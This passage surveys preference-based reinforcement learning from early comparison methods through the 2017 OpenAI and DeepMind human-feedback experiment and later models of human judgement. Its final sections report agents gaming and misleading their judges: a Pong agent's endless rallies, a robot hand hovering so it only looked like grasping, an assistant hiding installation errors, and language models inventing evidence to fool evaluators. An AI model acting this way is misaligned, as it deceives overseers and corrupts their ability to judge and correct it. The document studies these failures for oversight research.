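Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and σ sets how noisy the expert's answers are. If σ = 1 and runs i and j are at distances of 3 and 4 from the target behaviour, the expert prefers run i with probability Φ(1), or about 84 per cent. If the distances are instead 3 and 3.1, the probability is only about 54 per cent. The 2017 system allows for error in a similar way, using a logistic curve.

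Bayes' theorem turns the answers into beliefs about the target policy:

P(θ | answers) ∝ P(θ) × P(answer 1 | θ) × P(answer 2 | θ) × …

The first term, the prior, favours policies with small parameters. Each answer then lowers the probability of the policies under which that answer was unlikely. The resulting distribution has no simple formula, so the algorithm draws a large sample of plausible policies and uses the most probable one.

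Wilson and colleagues tried two ways of choosing questions. In query by disagreement, the algorithm draws two plausible policies and a starting situation, and asks about them if the policies would behave differently enough. The second method, expected belief change, considers many possible questions, calculates how far each answer would shift the agent's beliefs, and asks the question with the largest expected shift. A question has little value if nearly all the plausible policies predict the same answer.

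They tested both on four simulated control problems, and the agent learned the target policy in all of them. In mountain car, it needed more than 500 random questions to do as well as it did with 50 chosen for expected belief change. Choosing questions also helped greatly in a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart. Many different policies in these tasks behave almost identically, so random questions often showed two runs that were hard to tell apart. A person would presumably also find the chosen questions easier to answer.

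In the other two tasks, choosing questions made little difference. An agent learning to swing a jointed robot into a handstand needed only 25 random questions, which left little to improve. In the fourth task, the agent had to balance a bicycle, and each run covered 300 steps, or a few seconds of riding. From most positions the bicycle falls whatever the rider does, so runs from those positions would have looked alike. Wilson and colleagues therefore started every run close to balance, where random questions were already informative.

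As the bicycle example shows, short runs require someone to know which starting situations matter and the agent to be able to start from them, which usually means having a simulator. Whole runs avoid these requirements, but as Akrour and colleagues acknowledged in 2013, they probably lead to more mistakes because the expert has more to take in. Neither group compared its method with the other's.

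The expert in these tests was again a program. It knew the target policy and answered according to the same distance formula that the learner assumed, so the results show that the inference works when its assumptions are true. Those assumptions may often be false with people. If a robot does exactly what the person wants but starts a second late, a step-by-step comparison can put it far from the target, though the person may not mind. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, object that a meaningful distance is hard to define in many tasks and requires a lot of knowledge of the task. Akrour's method needs no such distance, because it learns from the ranking which differences matter.

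### Ranking actions instead of runs

Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, a German group, had started from a different problem with rewards in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011). Earlier researchers on the cancer task had set the reward for a patient's death at −60. The German group considered that number arbitrary and wanted an agent that could learn without it.

In a given situation, their algorithm tries each available action in a simulator, follows the current policy from then on, and repeats this many times to see which actions lead to better outcomes. Every clear difference becomes a training example of the form "in this situation, action a is better than action b". From these examples, the agent learns to rank all the actions in any situation, and its new policy is to take the top-ranked one. The process then repeats with the new policy.

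An earlier method learned only from situations in which one action was clearly the best, which wastes information when several actions are almost equally good. Cheng and colleagues tested both methods on mountain car and on balancing a pendulum, with 3 to 17 actions. As the number of actions grew, the older method's success rate fell, while the new method's hardly changed.

For the cancer task, the researchers replaced the reward with a rule for comparing treatments. A treatment the patient survives is better than one the patient doesn't. If the patient survives both, one treatment is better only if it is at least as good on both tumour size and toxicity. Otherwise the two are incomparable, and the agent learns nothing from the pair. The agent trained on 1,000 simulated patients, and they tested its policy on 200 more. On average, no fixed dose, and no random mixture of fixed doses, beat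 it on both measures.

This rule avoids an assumption built into APRIL's simulated expert, which added tumour size and toxicity together as if a unit of one were worth a unit of the other. But the rule doesn't help a doctor decide how much toxicity to accept for a smaller tumour.

No person took part in these experiments, and in the pendulum and mountain car tasks the comparisons came from ordinary numerical rewards. Comparing actions would be demanding for people because, as Wirth and colleagues point out, they would have to foresee where each action eventually leads, whereas someone comparing whole runs can look at the outcomes. In some areas, though, people have already made such judgements. In *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012) suggest using annotated chess games, in which experts mark moves with symbols from "!!" for an excellent move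 to "??" for a blunder.

### Who proposed what first

Akrour's and Cheng's groups presented their 2011 papers at the same conference, so neither can claim to have brought comparisons into reinforcement learning first. Fürnkranz and colleagues write that Akrour's group learned to rank policies, while their own group, Cheng's, learned to rank actions.

The 2017 survey includes a system that predates both, which Zucker and colleagues published in 2010. It used the same kind of ranking support vector machine to fit a score to comparisons of single states, then used a planning algorithm to find a route with a high score. Outside reinforcement learning, Brochu and colleagues had used comparisons in 2008 to help people find a computer-generated image they liked, as Akrour and colleagues acknowledge in the APRIL paper. The rule APRIL uses to choose its questions comes from research on recommendation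 systems.

The 2011 system from Akrour's group is the earliest in the survey that learned from comparisons of an agent's runs. APRIL added a principled way to choose the next run, and Wilson's group contributed short runs and a probabilistic model of the expert's answers. By the end of 2012, researchers had published most of the ideas now associated with the 2017 experiment by OpenAI and DeepMind.

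The early systems hadn't worked on a large scale. The survey estimates that methods which search directly among policies, as Akrour's and Wilson's do, typically handle fewer than 100 adjustable numbers, while a network that plays video games from the screen has far more. Many of the early systems also needed a simulator or a model of the environment. *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, 2016) removed that requirement by combining a reward learned from comparisons with an algorithm that learns from experience alone. The 2017 system used neural networks for both the policy and the reward model, and people made its comparisons.

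## A backflip from 900 comparisons: the 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind experiment

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used comparisons to train neural networks that play video games from the screen and control simulated robots with many joints. They also hired people who knew nothing about the algorithm to make comparisons.

### The aim and the debts

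Christiano and colleagues, from OpenAI and DeepMind, were motivated by safety. They wrote that it isn't clear, for example, how to calculate a reward for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg from a robot's sensor readings. They thought the difficulty of writing rewards lay behind recent concerns about misalignment between people's values and the objectives of AI systems, and that enabling people to communicate their actual objectives to agents would be a significant step towards addressing those concerns.

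The researchers wanted a method for tasks in which a person can recognise good behaviour but can't demonstrate it. It also had to work for non-experts, on large problems, and with little feedback. The last requirement was the hardest to meet, because reinforcement-learning agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and nobody can sit through all of it giving rewards. A reward model can replace the person for most of that time.

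Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as Akrour's APRIL and its 2014 successor, and that they asked for feedback much as Wilson's group had. Akrour's group had people compare whole runs, on tasks simple enough for hand-coded features. The 2017 team used short clips instead, so it could collect about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times as much human time. Wilson's agent had to start both runs from the same situation. The 2017 system didn't require this, so a person might have to compare a robot in mid-fall with one already lying on the ground. The team claimed credit for scaling the approach up to more complex behaviour than any earlier system had learned from human feedback.

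### Three processes at once

While the system trains, three processes run side by side.

The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the total reward that the reward model predicts. Because the reward model keeps changing, the team chose policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the policy's network directly to increase total reward and had worked with changing rewards before.

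Meanwhile, the system cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the agent's recent behaviour and shows them to a person. The person can choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". The system discards the "can't tell" answers. Contractors took three to five seconds per pair on average. Before judging clips from a video game, they had to play it for five minutes, since a short clip makes little sense to someone who has never seen the game.

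The third process fits the reward model to the answers and passes the updated model to the agent. For the robots, the reward model was a small network with two layers of 64 units. For the games, it was a larger image-processing network that scored four successive frames at a time.

The system collects most of its comparisons early. In the games, it collected 500 comparisons of an untrained agent's behaviour before training began, then gradually slowed to about half the initial rate after 5 million steps. This gives the agent a reasonable reward model to start from and leaves some comparisons for situations it reaches only later.

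The team took care that the agent could learn the goal only from the comparisons. They blacked out the score on the game screens. They removed early endings from the robot tasks, because ending a run whenever the robot fell over would signal that falling is bad.

### From an answer to a reward

To learn from a comparison, the algorithm needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. It gives each item a positive strength s, and item 1 beats item 2 with probability

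s₁ / (s₁ + s₂)

Rewards can be negative, so a clip's total reward can't serve as its strength. The team used the exponential of the total, which is always positive. If R₁ and R₂ are the predicted rewards of the two clips, added up over all their steps, then

P(1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(R₁) gives the second form, which shows that only the difference between the totals matters. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

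Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second. The probability that a person prefers the first is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. However, people sometimes press the wrong key even when one clip is obviously better. The team therefore assumed a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, which changes the probability to

0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.71

The loss measures how badly the reward model predicted the person's answer. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that answer. A tie counts as half an answer for each clip.

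| Person's answer | Loss without the allowance for random answers | Loss with it |
|---|---|---|
| First clip is better | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Second clip is better | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| Tie | 0.81 | 0.79 |

Training changes the network's weights to reduce the loss over all the stored answers. If the person chose the second clip, the loss falls when the network predicts more reward for that clip or less for the first. If the person chose the first clip, the weights change less because the network already predicted that answer. If the person called it a tie, the loss falls as the two clips' total predicted rewards get closer.

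The allowance matters most when the model is very confident. If the totals differ by 10 and the person picks the worse clip by accident, the loss is about 10 without the allowance and at most 3 with it. Without the allowance, that one mistake could distort the model.

The comparisons constrain only each clip's total reward. A 25-step clip with a total of 2 might have earned all of it at one step or a little at every step. Other comparisons, and the network's tendency to score similar images similarly, reduce this ambiguity but don't remove it. In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) consider this ambiguity a core limitation of such methods, because the model is trained to rank whole clips but the agent uses it to score single steps. Their algorithm scores only whole clips, even when it updates the policy, and outperformed established methods on simulated robot tasks.

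Comparisons also can't determine the reward's zero point. If the reward model adds the same amount to every step, both clips' totals rise equally, and its predictions of which clip a person will prefer stay the same. The team therefore shifted the predicted rewards to have a mean of zero. They also rescaled the rewards to a fixed spread, since doubling them all doesn't change which policy is best.

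Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that the position of zero does matter in tasks that can end early. The coffee robot loses 1 point per move, so it hurries to the desk. Adding 2 points to every move would leave all comparisons between equally long clips unchanged, but the robot would gain 1 point per move and do best by never arriving. The 2017 experiments avoided this problem because the team had removed the early endings.

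### Choosing what to ask

The system trains three reward models, each on its own random sample of the answers, in which some answers appear more than once and others not at all. It then puts the three models' predictions on the same scale and averages them to get the agent's reward.

The system also uses the differences between the models to choose its questions. It draws ten times as many pairs of clips as it needs and asks about those on which the three models disagree most. Suppose the models give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that a person will prefer the left clip in one pair, and all give 0.5 for another. At least two of the models must be wrong about the first pair. They agree that the clips in the second pair are about equally good, so an answer there would probably improve the models little. Wilson's query by disagreement relied on a similar idea.

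Christiano and colleagues called their rule for choosing questions a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing them at random. They would have preferred to estimate how much each answer would improve the agent, as APRIL tries to do.

### Results on robots and games

The team first used tasks that already had a reward function. They hid this true reward from the agent and used it to score the agent after training. They compared training from human judgments with training from a program that always preferred the clip with more true reward, and with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward.

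The experiment included eight simulated robot tasks, such as running, swimming and balancing a pole. With 700 comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all of them, although training was less stable. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, depending on the task.

Human answers worked clearly better than the program's on one task, in which a four-legged robot called Ant learns to walk. The contractors' instructions put standing upright first and speed second, which helped the robot learn. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. The credit belongs partly to whoever wrote the instructions, since the researchers gave the contractors their criteria for this and the other robot tasks. For the one-legged robot Hopper, for example, the instructions specified which joint to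 watch, which direction it should move and how to break a tie.

The seven Atari games were harder. The team collected 5,500 human comparisons for each, and these generally worked as well as the same number from the program or slightly worse. Often, about 40 per cent fewer comparisons from the program worked just as well. To explain the shortfall, Christiano and colleagues suggest that contractors made mistakes, disagreed with one another, and worked at uneven hours, so that too many answers covered the same stage of training.

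| Game | Result |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | 3,300 of the program's comparisons matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Seaquest | The program's comparisons eventually came close, but the agent learned more slowly |
| Qbert | The same was true of the program's comparisons, but with human ones the agent never got past the first level |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | The agent improved substantially with the program's comparisons but never caught up |
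| Enduro | Human comparisons beat the ordinary algorithm trained on the true score |

In Enduro, a driving game, the agent scores points by overtaking other cars. An agent that steers at random hardly ever overtakes, so the score gives it almost nothing to learn from. The program's comparisons have the same weakness. People, however, tended to prefer any clip in which the car made progress towards passing another, and this gave the agent something to learn from. DeepMind's own account of the project, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), describes the final performance as superhuman.

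In Qbert, a character hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its blocks, and the team suspected that short clips of the game were confusing to judge. Leike and colleagues listed Qbert and Breakout as games in which the system "failed to work at all".

The human results come from a single run per task, while the other results are averages of three or five runs, so small differences between people and the program may be due to chance. One of the researchers judged two of the robot tasks because the team was short of time.

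### The backflip

For tasks that already have a good reward function, nobody needs human comparisons. The team therefore also tried three behaviours that had none.

In the best-known example, Hopper learned from about 900 comparisons to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. A person made the comparisons in less than an hour. In that time the agent gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017).

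The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for the backflip by hand. In slightly simplified notation, it is

reward = b × (1 + 0.3h + 0.1v + 0.05s)

where b is the speed of backward rotation, h is the robot's height, v measures how hard its joints are driving its movement, and s is its backward speed. An agent trained on this formula did manage to flip, but OpenAI considered the result "a lot less elegant".

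The formula has no term for how the robot lands. The researchers could have added one, tested it, and then found something else they had forgotten. A judge can prefer the neater of two landings without having anticipated that neatness would matter.

The comparison is only an anecdote, though. The researchers themselves gave the feedback for the new behaviours, wrote the competing reward by hand, and decided which flip looked better. The handwritten reward is also easier to inspect, because it fits on a line and anyone can see what it leaves out. The learned reward consists of thousands of network weights, and the team checked it mainly by watching what the agent did.

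In another experiment, the team used 800 comparisons to train a two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah to move forward on one leg, again in under an hour. They also used about 1,300 comparisons to train an Enduro agent to drive alongside other cars instead of overtaking them. The agent stayed almost exactly level with them for much of the game but had trouble when the background changed. Because this goal conflicts with the game's own score, the result shows that the comparisons were steering the agent.

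### The endless rallies in Pong

The team removed parts of the system one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The program answered all the questions in these tests.

The most revealing failure came when the researchers asked people for all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, a simple tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. It then played extremely long rallies, repeating the same sequence of moves.

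The agent plays badly at first, so the early comparisons show mostly bad play. The reward model can learn from them that missing the ball is bad, but they probably include too few good shots for it to learn that scoring is better than merely returning the ball. Once the agent improves, it reaches situations that no comparison covered. Leike and colleagues explain that the model can overestimate the reward in these situations, which encourages the agent to seek them out. In this case, hitting the ball back and forth earned more predicted reward than winning a point.

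The boat in CoastRunners had done much the same with a handwritten score. Learning the reward from comparisons therefore doesn't by itself prevent reward hacking, but it has the advantage that the reward can still change. If people keep comparing clips, they will eventually see a rally next to a winning shot, and their choice will lower the predicted reward for rallying. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training.

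Continued feedback helps only if the judge can see the problem. In a clip of less than two seconds, an aimless rally looks like competent play. The judge can say that scoring is better, but no single clip shows that the agent has been rallying for ten minutes, which someone watching the whole match would notice immediately.

On the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning to predict each clip's true total reward, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. In the games, where the team had limited the rewards to a narrow range, neither approach was consistently better. The program supplied exact totals, so these tests didn't compare human choices with human ratings. The team did find that people were much more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them.

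Clips also worked much better than single frames on the robot tasks. Longer clips taught the model more per clip but less per frame. Christiano and colleagues found that shortening clips to less than one or two seconds saved hardly any time, because people still needed a moment to understand them.

### What "less than 1 per cent" means

The paper reports that people gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment. In the Atari experiments, people compared 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips. These clips cover at most 275,000 steps, about 0.55 per cent of the 50 million steps for which the agents trained. Leike and colleagues put the figure for the system in general at around 0.1 per cent.

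Watching all 50 million steps at normal speed would take more than 900 hours. Answering 5,000 questions took about five hours, which would cost around $36 at the US minimum wage. The computing for the same run cost about $25. Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing the number of questions much further would help little, because people's time was no longer the main expense.

The percentage measures human effort and is a poor guide to how reliable the oversight is. It falls as an agent trains for longer, even if the overseer learns nothing more about the agent. The reward model scores all the behaviour the person doesn't see, and the Pong agent shows what can happen when that behaviour differs from what the person has seen.

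The human time needed also depends on how quickly a person can judge a clip. Anyone can tell within four seconds whether a robot is upright. In The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer*, Dario Amodei, one of the OpenAI researchers, said the results were limited to very simple environments. He suggested that people could convey more in less time by using language or by pointing to the part of the screen that shows good behaviour, much as Sophie's players had pointed at the bowl. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses language by adding people's reasons to their choices, such as "smoother" or "safer clearance" for a path around obstacles.

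### What are people comparing?

The Bradley-Terry formula, as the 2017 team used it, assumes that people add up the reward inside each clip and tend to prefer the clip with the higher total. Knox and colleagues call this total the partial return and think the assumption is wrong.

In one example, a car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In another clip, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return (the sum of rewards within the clip) because it contains no penalty, while the second contains a small one for the scrape. Most people would presumably prefer the second.

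Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how far the agent fell short of the best it could have done, which they call regret. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

regret = V(start) − (R + V(end))

where R is the reward inside the clip and V is the return that an ideal agent would collect from a given situation onwards.

The coffee robot receives 10 points at the desk and loses 1 per move, so V is 6 when it is four moves away and 8 when it is two moves away. In one clip it goes from four moves away to two, and in another it does the reverse. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so under the 2017 formula people are equally likely to choose either. The regret is 6 − (−2 + 8) = 0 for the approaching robot and 8 − (−2 + 6) = 4 for the retreating one. If negated regrets replace the totals in the Bradley-Terry formula, a person prefers the approaching robot with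 probability 0.98.

To test this, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game in which a van crosses a grid, and told them what each event was worth. They analysed 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The regret model predicted the answers with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57, 54 and 50 per cent for the answer the person gave. Regret did better, but neither model predicted individual answers well. With enough comparisons, both models led to nearly optimal policies, but regret succeeded more often when there were few comparisons.

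They also found a mathematical problem with partial return. Suppose an agent can choose between a safe option worth nothing and a gamble with an even chance of a win or a 10-point loss. The gamble is worth taking if a win is worth 11 points but not if it is worth 9. In both cases, a person who always prefers the higher total will rank winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing, so the agent can't learn from their answers whether to gamble. It could learn how much a win is worth only if the person made occasional mistakes, which became rarer as the gap in reward grew. Under the regret model, the person judges the decision to gamble and ignores the luck, so the agent can learn the best policy even if the person makes no mistakes.

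Regret also relies on a strong assumption, that people know what the best behaviour would be. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, describe a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right of a grid. The person wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left will reappear on the right, and so prefers that it go left. An agent that knows the grid, and assumes the person does too, will conclude that there is something valuable on the left. Marklund and Van Roy suggest adding the person's expectation of future reward to the partial return, and learning that expectation separately from the reward. The agent can then attribute the choice to a mistaken belief.

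*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) makes the less demanding assumption that people estimate how well the agent they are watching would do if it kept behaving the same way, so they don't need to know the best policy. Its algorithm learns directly from comparisons of clips, without a reward model. The paper's analysis and a small experiment suggest that clips can be too short as well as too long.

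The choice between these models affects what the agent learns. If people favour a clip because they expect it to lead to a reward later, a system based on partial return will treat the step towards that reward as a reward in itself. This can be useful, and it probably explains the success in Enduro, where people rewarded progress before any overtaking. But Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how it can go badly wrong. Their agent spends a long time in a neutral state, passes through an unpleasant state where it loses 1 point, collects a large reward, and starts again.

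If the wait lasts 100 steps and the reward is 20, the full cycle earns about 0.19 points per step. Suppose the reward model gives the unpleasant state 1 point because people were pleased to see the agent get that far. The agent can then collect 1 predicted point on every step by staying there, but it actually loses a point on every step, which is the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove this for their small example and leave a general theorem to later work.

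They, like Marklund and Van Roy, also cite the 2017 experiment as evidence that people's choices include expected rewards. Christiano and colleagues suggested that their learned reward favoured behaviour that usually leads to high reward, which might explain why 1,400 comparisons worked slightly better than the true reward on the robot tasks. But those 1,400 comparisons came from the program, which compared only the rewards inside each clip. The effect must have come from the way the model spread credit over the steps, so it isn't evidence of how people choose. The human judgements in Enduro are better evidence.

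The 2017 instructions may also have reduced the problem. Contractors were told to choose the clip "in which better things happen", to judge only what they saw, and to ignore how the agent had got there. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues later tested similar wording in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). People's choices moved slightly towards partial return when they were asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?", though each group had only nine people. Training people to calculate partial return had a clearer effect, but in a new game, trained people followed partial return less closely than untrained people followed regret.

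Showing people each clip's true total reward may not be enough to make them choose the clip with the higher total. In a study in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers saw these totals above the videos as a guide for close cases. In some comparisons, most of them still chose the clip with the lower total, because a robot can score well and look clumsy.

The formula remains in common use. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) uses it as one of two ways to fit a reward model, with an AI model that interprets images in place of the human judge. The 2017 system assumed that everyone had the same 10 per cent chance of answering at random. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues refined this in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2026), using one number for how deliberately a person chooses and another for how well they know the true reward. In their simulations, an agent found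 better policies when it had information about how competent its judge was.

If people don't compare clips by total reward, experiments with simulated judges also become harder to interpret. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses whole runs instead of clips because simulated judges that add up the reward in short clips don't match human judgements. The program that answered the questions in the 2017 team's tests also judged clips by adding up the reward in each.

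## The robot hand that only appeared to grasp: when behaviour misleads its judge

OpenAI's announcement of the 2017 method described a failure as well as the backflip. The researchers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, and people judged videos of its attempts. The hand learned to hover in front of the object, where on camera it looked as if it had taken hold, and the judges approved. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people estimate depth.

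OpenAI published a short animation and no numbers, so it is unclear how often the hand fooled people. The case is still instructive because even careful judges could have been fooled. A longer video from the same camera would have looked just as convincing, whereas someone watching a whole match of Pong would have noticed the endless rallies.

### Why approval favoured hovering

The hand can learn to mislead its judge without planning to. Early in training it moves more or less at random, and in some clips it happens to pass in front of the object. A judge will prefer one of these clips to one of the hand waving in empty space. The reward model then predicts more reward when the hand covers the object on screen, and the policy changes to make this happen more often. The reward model is correctly predicting what people will prefer, as it was trained to do.

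An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that real attempts to grasp succeed 40 per cent of the time, and that judges can always tell whether they succeeded. Suppose also that hovering in front of the object looks like a successful grasp 95 per cent of the time but never is one. If a successful grasp is worth 1, the two behaviours compare as follows.

| Behaviour | Average approval | True value |
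|---|---|---|
| Trying to grasp | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Hovering | 0.95 | 0 |

Training on approval favours hovering, whose true value is zero. Collecting more judgements doesn't help, because they only measure hovering's 0.95 approval rate more precisely. But if judges recognise hovering as a failure more than 60 per cent of the time, its approval falls below grasping's 0.40 and training favours grasping. Early in training, however, when perhaps 2 per cent of real attempts succeed, a trick that fools people in one clip out of thirty earns more approval than trying to grasp. Tricks therefore have the greatest advantage on tasks that the agent can't yet do.

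The white lines lowered the 95 per cent figure. They gave the judges better information about the scene but none about the agent. An explanation of the agent might have worked too. If the judges could have seen that the reward model gave points for covering the object on screen, they might have realised what was wrong. A saliency map would probably have been less useful, since it might highlight the hand and the object whether the agent was grasping or hovering.

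Suppose the hand really does grasp the ball, but only because the ball is red. Every clip shows a real grasp, so no camera angle would reveal the problem until someone changed the ball's colour. Better views can expose a failure that is already happening, but to anticipate a future one, the overseer has to test the agent in new situations or learn what drives its choices.

### A theory of judging from a partial view

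Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens in general when the agent can see everything and the judge can't. The judge sees an observation O(s) of each run s and forms a belief about what probably happened. They then compare runs by their expected return under that belief, with the same kind of allowance for error as in the 2017 formula. The learning algorithm wrongly assumes that the judge saw everything. If the same run always produces the same observation, then with unlimited comparisons the algorithm learns

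G_obs(s) = the average of G(s′) over the runs s′ that the judge thinks possible after seeing O(s)

up to a constant, where G is the true return. A run on which G_obs is higher than G has an overestimation error, and a run on which it is lower has an underestimation error. If E⁺ and E⁻ are the averages of these errors over a policy's runs, then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

where J is the policy's true expected return and J_obs is how good it looks to the judge.

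Suppose a policy trained on approval looks better than the truly best policy but is actually worse. Its J_obs is higher and its J is lower, so E⁺ − E⁻, the judge's overestimation minus its underestimation, must be higher too. Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of two failures must then occur. In deceptive inflation, the policy looks better because it increases the judge's overestimation. In overjustification, the policy reduces the judge's underestimation but sacrifices true return.

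*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality: the policy must gain at least as much from the judge's errors as it loses in true return. In the invented example, hovering gains 0.95 from the judge's errors and loses 0.40 in true return.

Lang and colleagues illustrate both failures with an assistant that installs software while its user reads only a log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention a package, the user can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failed installation. A user who rarely suspects hiding will prefer this log to one that shows an error, so the assistant learns to hide errors.

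A user's suspicion also causes problems. In a second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, but the assistant can produce a long, detailed log that the user would rather not read. If the user tends to assume that silence means the assistant skipped the job, the assistant learns to produce the log every time. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

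An algorithm can correct for the judge's limited view if it is given an accurate model of what the judge sees and how they interpret it. In four small tests with a simulated judge, the corrected algorithm found the best policy three times and the ordinary one never did. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the judge's answers hadn't fully determined the goal. In the first example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant added the command that hides errors, so no number of comparisons can show how the user values each case separately.

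*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) makes the correction less demanding by describing the judge's beliefs in terms of a few features, such as "the hand is holding the ball". If the judge approved a hovering hand because they believed it was holding the ball, the algorithm should credit the approval to holding, so that hovering earns nothing. But someone has to know what the judge believed, and anyone who knew that about the robot hand would already have discovered the trick. Lang and Forré suggest using large pretrained models to help represent people's beliefs, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this.

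The 2024 theory also gives a reason to explain agents, because in principle knowing the agent can make up for a poor view of the scene. Someone who knew that the hand always hovers wouldn't need the white lines. If the judge knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about the environment, J_obs would equal J even if they saw nothing. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and no practical explanation conveys a whole policy.

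### Language models that became more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) collected 150 hours of human judgements to find out whether training on approval makes language models better at fooling people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for the 2017 method and its descendants.

In the first task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people with experience of such reading had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, a model wrote a program, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, during which they could write and run their own tests. Correct judgements earned more money, and nobody knew whether an output came from the model before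 or after training.

For the questions, Wen and colleagues trained against two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and the other to the general preferences of chatbot users. For the programs, they had too few judgements to fit a reward model, so they imitated the students' testing instead. Students in a pilot study had written two or three simple tests per program, so training rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark.

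| | Questions, specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Judgements that were wrong, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate. With two options, an error rate of 58.5 per cent is worse than tossing a coin. Lack of effort doesn't explain the change, because readers used the full three minutes both times and students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues trained the models on actual correctness instead, their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

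The trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence, including statistics. Its programs were harder to read, so students relied on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. One such program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3 per cent, and its mistake was easy to find.

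The arguments were also explanations of a sort, since they gave reasons for the model's choice. Training on approval made them more persuasive but did not make the answers more accurate. An overseer who relies on an agent's explanation of its own behaviour has the same problem if that explanation also affects the agent's reward.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since criticised the training setup in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that the code for the question task cut the passages from about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to fewer than 500 during training. GPT-4o rated 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened passages as lacking the information needed to answer. The reward models didn't receive the passage at all. Because the language model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, training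 could improve little except persuasiveness. The robot hand would be in the same position if real grasps almost never succeeded.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but supplied the full passages, used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy was again close to chance, but it no longer fell as the predicted reward rose. The missing text therefore isn't the whole explanation. They didn't repeat the human judging or retrain in the other two settings.

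The LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen's group, who say that shortening text is common in training software and that withholding the passage simulates people who have no time to check a long document. The critics' case is still strong, because the original paper presented its setup as standard practice and didn't mention either restriction. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how often ordinary training produces misleading models. It does show that a model trained on a signal that can't check the facts can learn to fool real people, even when they have the passage in front of them.

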